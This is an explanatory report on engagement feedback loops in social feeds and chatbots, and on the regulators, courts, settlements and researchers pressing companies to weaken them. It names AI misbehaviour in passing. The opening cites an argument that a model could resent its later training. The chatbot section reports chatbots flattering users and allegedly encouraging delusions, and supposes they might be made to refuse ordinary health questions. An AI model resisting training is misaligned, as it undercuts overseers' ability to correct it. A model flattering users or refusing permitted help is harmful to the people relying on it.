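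Adding good examples pushes the model in the other direction, with a fairly small loss of general ability. Average scores on tests of that ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Developers can also add the examples late. A model given about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of its initial training, made bad choices 15.2% of the time once finished, compared with 13.2% for a model given examples throughout. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that such examples might give a model a distrustful character that later training could not easily remove. The post concedes that the evidence is weak, and a reply argues that a model without any such preparation is more likely to resent its later training.

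Anyone who writes can in principle change this part of the loop, but the full set of good examples came to more than five billion tokens, roughly the length of 40,000 novels, and language models wrote most of them. A few thousand novels' worth would be enough if developers added it late in training. Developers would still decide whether to include it and what counts as good behaviour, and Tice and colleagues point out that the same technique could teach a model the values of people with bad intentions.

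## Who could make companies change these systems?

Companies know several ways to weaken these loops, but a platform that gives up some engagement to do so may lose users to one that doesn't. Regulators, courts, users and outside researchers can all put pressure on companies, each affecting a different part of the loop.

### Why neither company moves first

Two hypothetical video apps have 100 million users each (all the numbers are invented). Each user brings in $100 a year if the app ranks for engagement, or $90 if it accepts a limit on such ranking, because people then watch a little less. Ranking for engagement also costs an app $2 billion a year in lawsuits, moderation and lost advertisers. If only one app accepts the limit, 30 million of its users move to the other. The table shows what each app earns in a year, in billions of dollars.

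| | B ranks for engagement | B accepts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A ranks for engagement | A 8.0, B 8.0 | A 11.0, B 6.3 |
| A accepts the limit | A 6.3, B 11.0 | A 9.0, B 9.0 |

Both apps would earn more with a common limit (9 each) than without one (8 each). But each app earns more by ranking for engagement, whatever the other does, so neither adopts the limit alone. A private agreement would be hard to keep, because either app could break it by quietly adjusting a few weights. Competition law also restricts deals between rivals about their products.

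A penalty of more than $2 billion a year for ranking by engagement would make the limit the better choice for each app, whatever the other did. Loyal users would have the same effect. If only 5 million people switched apps, an app that accepted the limit alone would earn $8.55 billion, compared with $8 billion if it didn't. So the case for forcing companies to act depends partly on how much restraint costs them.

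The experimental results are mixed. A newest-first feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook, and Guess and colleagues found that Instagram users with such a feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. This is the kind of switching assumed in the example, but a newest-first feed is a crude form of restraint. More selective changes to ranking had little effect on use, and one set of changes on X slightly increased it. For chatbots, the main evidence is that people said they were more inclined to return to one that approved of them.

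All these studies changed the product for a few people whose friends stayed on the platform, which gave the participants a reason to stay too. If a whole platform became less absorbing, it might lose a few users at first, then more as people followed their friends in leaving.

Companies often act as though restraint would hurt their business. In 2020 Zuckerberg would not extend a change that reduced false content if it materially hurt Facebook's engagement objective. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta's 2026 settlement over teenagers' use of its apps also depends partly on its competitors. A company in App A's position would want such a condition, and would also have a reason to exaggerate to regulators how much restraint would hurt it.

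### What European law requires of feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives extra duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to minors, well-being and elections.

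Without profiling, a feed can't learn from a user's history, which weakens the feedback loop between that user and the feed, but it can still promote whatever is popular with other users. Companies can also make the unprofiled feed tiresome to use. In October 2025, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Facebook and Instagram users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app.

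The duty on systemic risk goes further because it applies to the default feed. In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this duty. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. It judged the existing time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. In July it made similar findings against Meta, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

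A second finding against TikTok, on 6 November, is about the feedback loop itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok called the finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

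TikTok tries to prevent such sequences with "dispersion models", which space out similar videos that are acceptable singly but may do harm in bulk. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company's risk report supports this measure. In the report, TikTok doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates. It rates the remaining risk "Medium", citing videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rule, so the removals don't show whether somebody still gets a fifth video about loneliness, and nobody outside TikTok can tell whether the measure works.

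The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024, and its findings on the design of the feed are still preliminary. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that TikTok made binding commitments on advertising transparency in December 2025. On the remaining issues, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that ByteDance hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion, far above the $2 billion in the two-app example. But if a company thought it had only a one in ten chance of paying in any year, the expected cost would be $1.1 billion, which is less than that $2 billion, and it would keep ranking for engagement.

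### An off switch, or a different default

Two proposals would add to these rules. Both contain the term "addictive design", which had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would make companies provide effective controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act would also treat a decision to keep using a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then cover a design that manipulates people into scrolling for another hour, even if they buy nothing. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that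 the Commission could enforce some of the rules itself, with fines of up to 6% of turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much to users. This is a good objection, and the Commission's own reasoning about TikTok supports it. If users dismiss a reminder to stop watching, many will probably never look for a switch that turns off autoplay. Requiring autoplay to be off by default would affect even users who never open the settings.

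The KIDS Act, proposed in September, takes the more forceful approach for children. It would ban social media accounts for children under 13 and set a minimum age of 15 for opening one independently, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026). Children aged 13 and 14 could use "mini accounts" through a parent's account for up to an hour a day. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the act would also switch off AI chatbots for minors. These rules would reduce the time children spend in the feedback loop, but they wouldn't change its effects on adults, who write most of what children will find when they turn 15.

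### American laws and the free-speech objection

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that forbid platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Both laws roughly define these as feeds that rank posts using data about the user. The New York attorney general's office published draft rules in September 2025, and the state's ban starts 180 days after it issues the final rules.

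NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand while the case continued, but blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. The judges thought that whether personalised feeds count as protected speech might depend on the platform. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought separate challenges.

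In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as protected expression when the platform applies its own standards. It did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave. If the protection doesn't cover such feeds, American lawmakers could restrict ranking by clicks more easily than they could require a better method. A law ordering platforms to favour bridging, for example, would impose the government's editorial standard on them.

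Age limits raise a further objection, because a platform can't identify minors without checking adults too. Some adults will avoid political or medical discussions if they have to prove who they are first.

The American government has also criticised the EU's actions against technology companies as censorship, and the dispute has led to threats of tariffs, according to PPC Land. The censorship charge is weak against a rule on autoplay, which applies to every video whatever its message. It is stronger against the "rabbit hole" finding, because somebody has to decide which subjects become harmful when repeated. That decision is difficult because a video about depression, for example, may be what first persuades a viewer to see a doctor.

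### When a government chooses what to promote

China shows how far such powers can go. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and European campaigners would welcome some of them. Users can turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels a system uses to describe them. Companies must not design algorithms that lead people into addiction. Services that could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state.

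The same rules require companies to uphold "mainstream values", spread "positive energy", and display approved kinds of material prominently on home pages and in lists of popular searches. A government can therefore change ranking across an entire industry, so no company has to change before its competitors do. It can also use that power to make criticism of itself harder to find, and users who never see the criticism can't easily tell that it has been hidden.

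Courts and a free press can limit the abuse of European law, but "systemic risk" is a broad term, and the Digital Services Act applies it to civic discourse as well as to health. An official who wanted to suppress an opposition party's posts could call them a risk to elections. Rules about features, such as autoplay or notifications at night, are harder to abuse than rules about subjects, because they require officials to make fewer judgments about what people say. But they are less useful against a ranking formula that favours hostile posts.

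### Lawsuits over addictive design

American plaintiffs have moved faster than European regulators. A 1996 federal law protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, so the plaintiffs have sued over the platforms' design instead. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

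The states had more leverage. In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial, alleging that it knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger (Ruwitch, 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*). Less than ten days after the trial began, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion (American Enterprise Institute, 2026, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*).

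The main settlement costs Meta as much as 2,850 verdicts the size of the Los Angeles one, and more than the maximum European fine estimated above for ByteDance. Companies now have a reason to count addictive design as a serious expense, represented by the $2 billion a year in the two-app example.

Meta also agreed to restrict teenagers' late-night access and limit their daily time on its apps. It will also limit likes for teenagers, according to Lecher's *Meta to pay $17 billion* (2026). People learn from likes what to post, so limiting them could directly weaken one part of the loop. The limit on likes also resembles the California rule that the appeals court blocked, which suggests that states can sometimes get through a settlement what they can't impose by law. But time limits don't change the ranking formula, so a teenager with one hour a day could spend it in the same kind of feed as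 before.

The bigger limitation is that a court needs an injured person. A teenager with depression can show a jury medical records and a history of use. Nobody can sue over a nastier election campaign or over people writing more alike than they used to, though these changes matter most for culture. A settlement also ends the public release of evidence. More evidence may come from other cases, such as a trial of Meta and Snap in which jury selection began in late October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

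### Cases against chatbot companies

Similar pressure on chatbot companies began later and has not yet produced a comparable outcome. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed in October. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

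These cases could make sycophancy expensive for companies, which thumbs-up ratings will not do. A plaintiff can quote every message in a conversation, so there is better evidence of what a chatbot contributed than there is for a feed. It is still difficult to prove that the chatbot caused the harm if the user was already becoming ill. Companies might also respond by making chatbots refuse more questions about health or family conflict, which would protect the companies but do less for people who have nobody else to ask.

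### Letting users choose who ranks

Middleware is software from an independent provider that ranks or filters posts on somebody else's platform. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed it in 2020 to reduce platforms' power over public debate without handing that power to governments. A user could stay on a platform with all their friends but have a newspaper, a church or a university rank the posts they see. In the two-app example, people who disliked engagement ranking could avoid it without leaving the app.

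Large platforms have little reason to cooperate. In 2021 the developer Louis Barclay withdrew a browser extension after Facebook threatened legal action against him. The extension let people empty their feeds by unfollowing everyone at once. Privacy is a more legitimate reason to resist, because an outside ranking service has to read posts by a user's friends, who never agreed to share them with it.

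Bluesky has built this kind of choice into its network. Since 2023, anyone with the technical skill has been able to create a feed that others can subscribe to, and within about a year users had made tens of thousands. That figure doesn't measure how many people read the feeds. Likes on Bluesky are public but reading is not, so only Bluesky and a feed's operator can count its regular readers.

In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, only 24% of participants had been using the newest-first feed beforehand, although it was one tap away. Presumably fewer would find an outside service and decide whether to trust it. If three quarters of the audience keeps the default, politicians and publishers will keep writing for it, and people who chose something else will still see those posts.

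Another problem is that the platform keeps the advertising income, while the middleware provider has to pay for scoring an enormous number of posts. A provider that sold advertising to cover its costs would have its own reason to keep people scrolling.

### Data for people outside the companies

All these routes depend on knowing what a system does, and outsiders rarely have the records needed to measure a feedback loop. For TikTok's "rabbit holes", Isola lists what they would need to know: how often similar videos were recommended after a first viewing, whether the videos became more extreme, and whether such sequences kept people watching for longer. TikTok's risk report has little information on any of these.

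Access to platform data has become worse in some ways. X ended free research access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to track what spread on Facebook. Browser extensions replace only part of this lost access.

In Europe, by contrast, the DSA requires large platforms to share public data with qualified researchers. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for internal data about systemic risks, which can include the results of companies' own A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly chosen users. These results would be especially valuable because researchers can't tell from logs alone what the system caused. In October 2025 the European Commission made preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing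 such access.

The main objection is again privacy. A record detailed enough to show how a feed changed somebody's interests also reveals those interests, and a stolen copy would be useful to blackmailers and political campaigns. Researchers can work inside a secure system that releases only statistical results, but then they depend on the company to supply complete and accurate data. For example, Meta made emergency changes during its 2020 experiments, and even an outsider with a perfect copy of the feed data could have misread it without a dated list of those changes.
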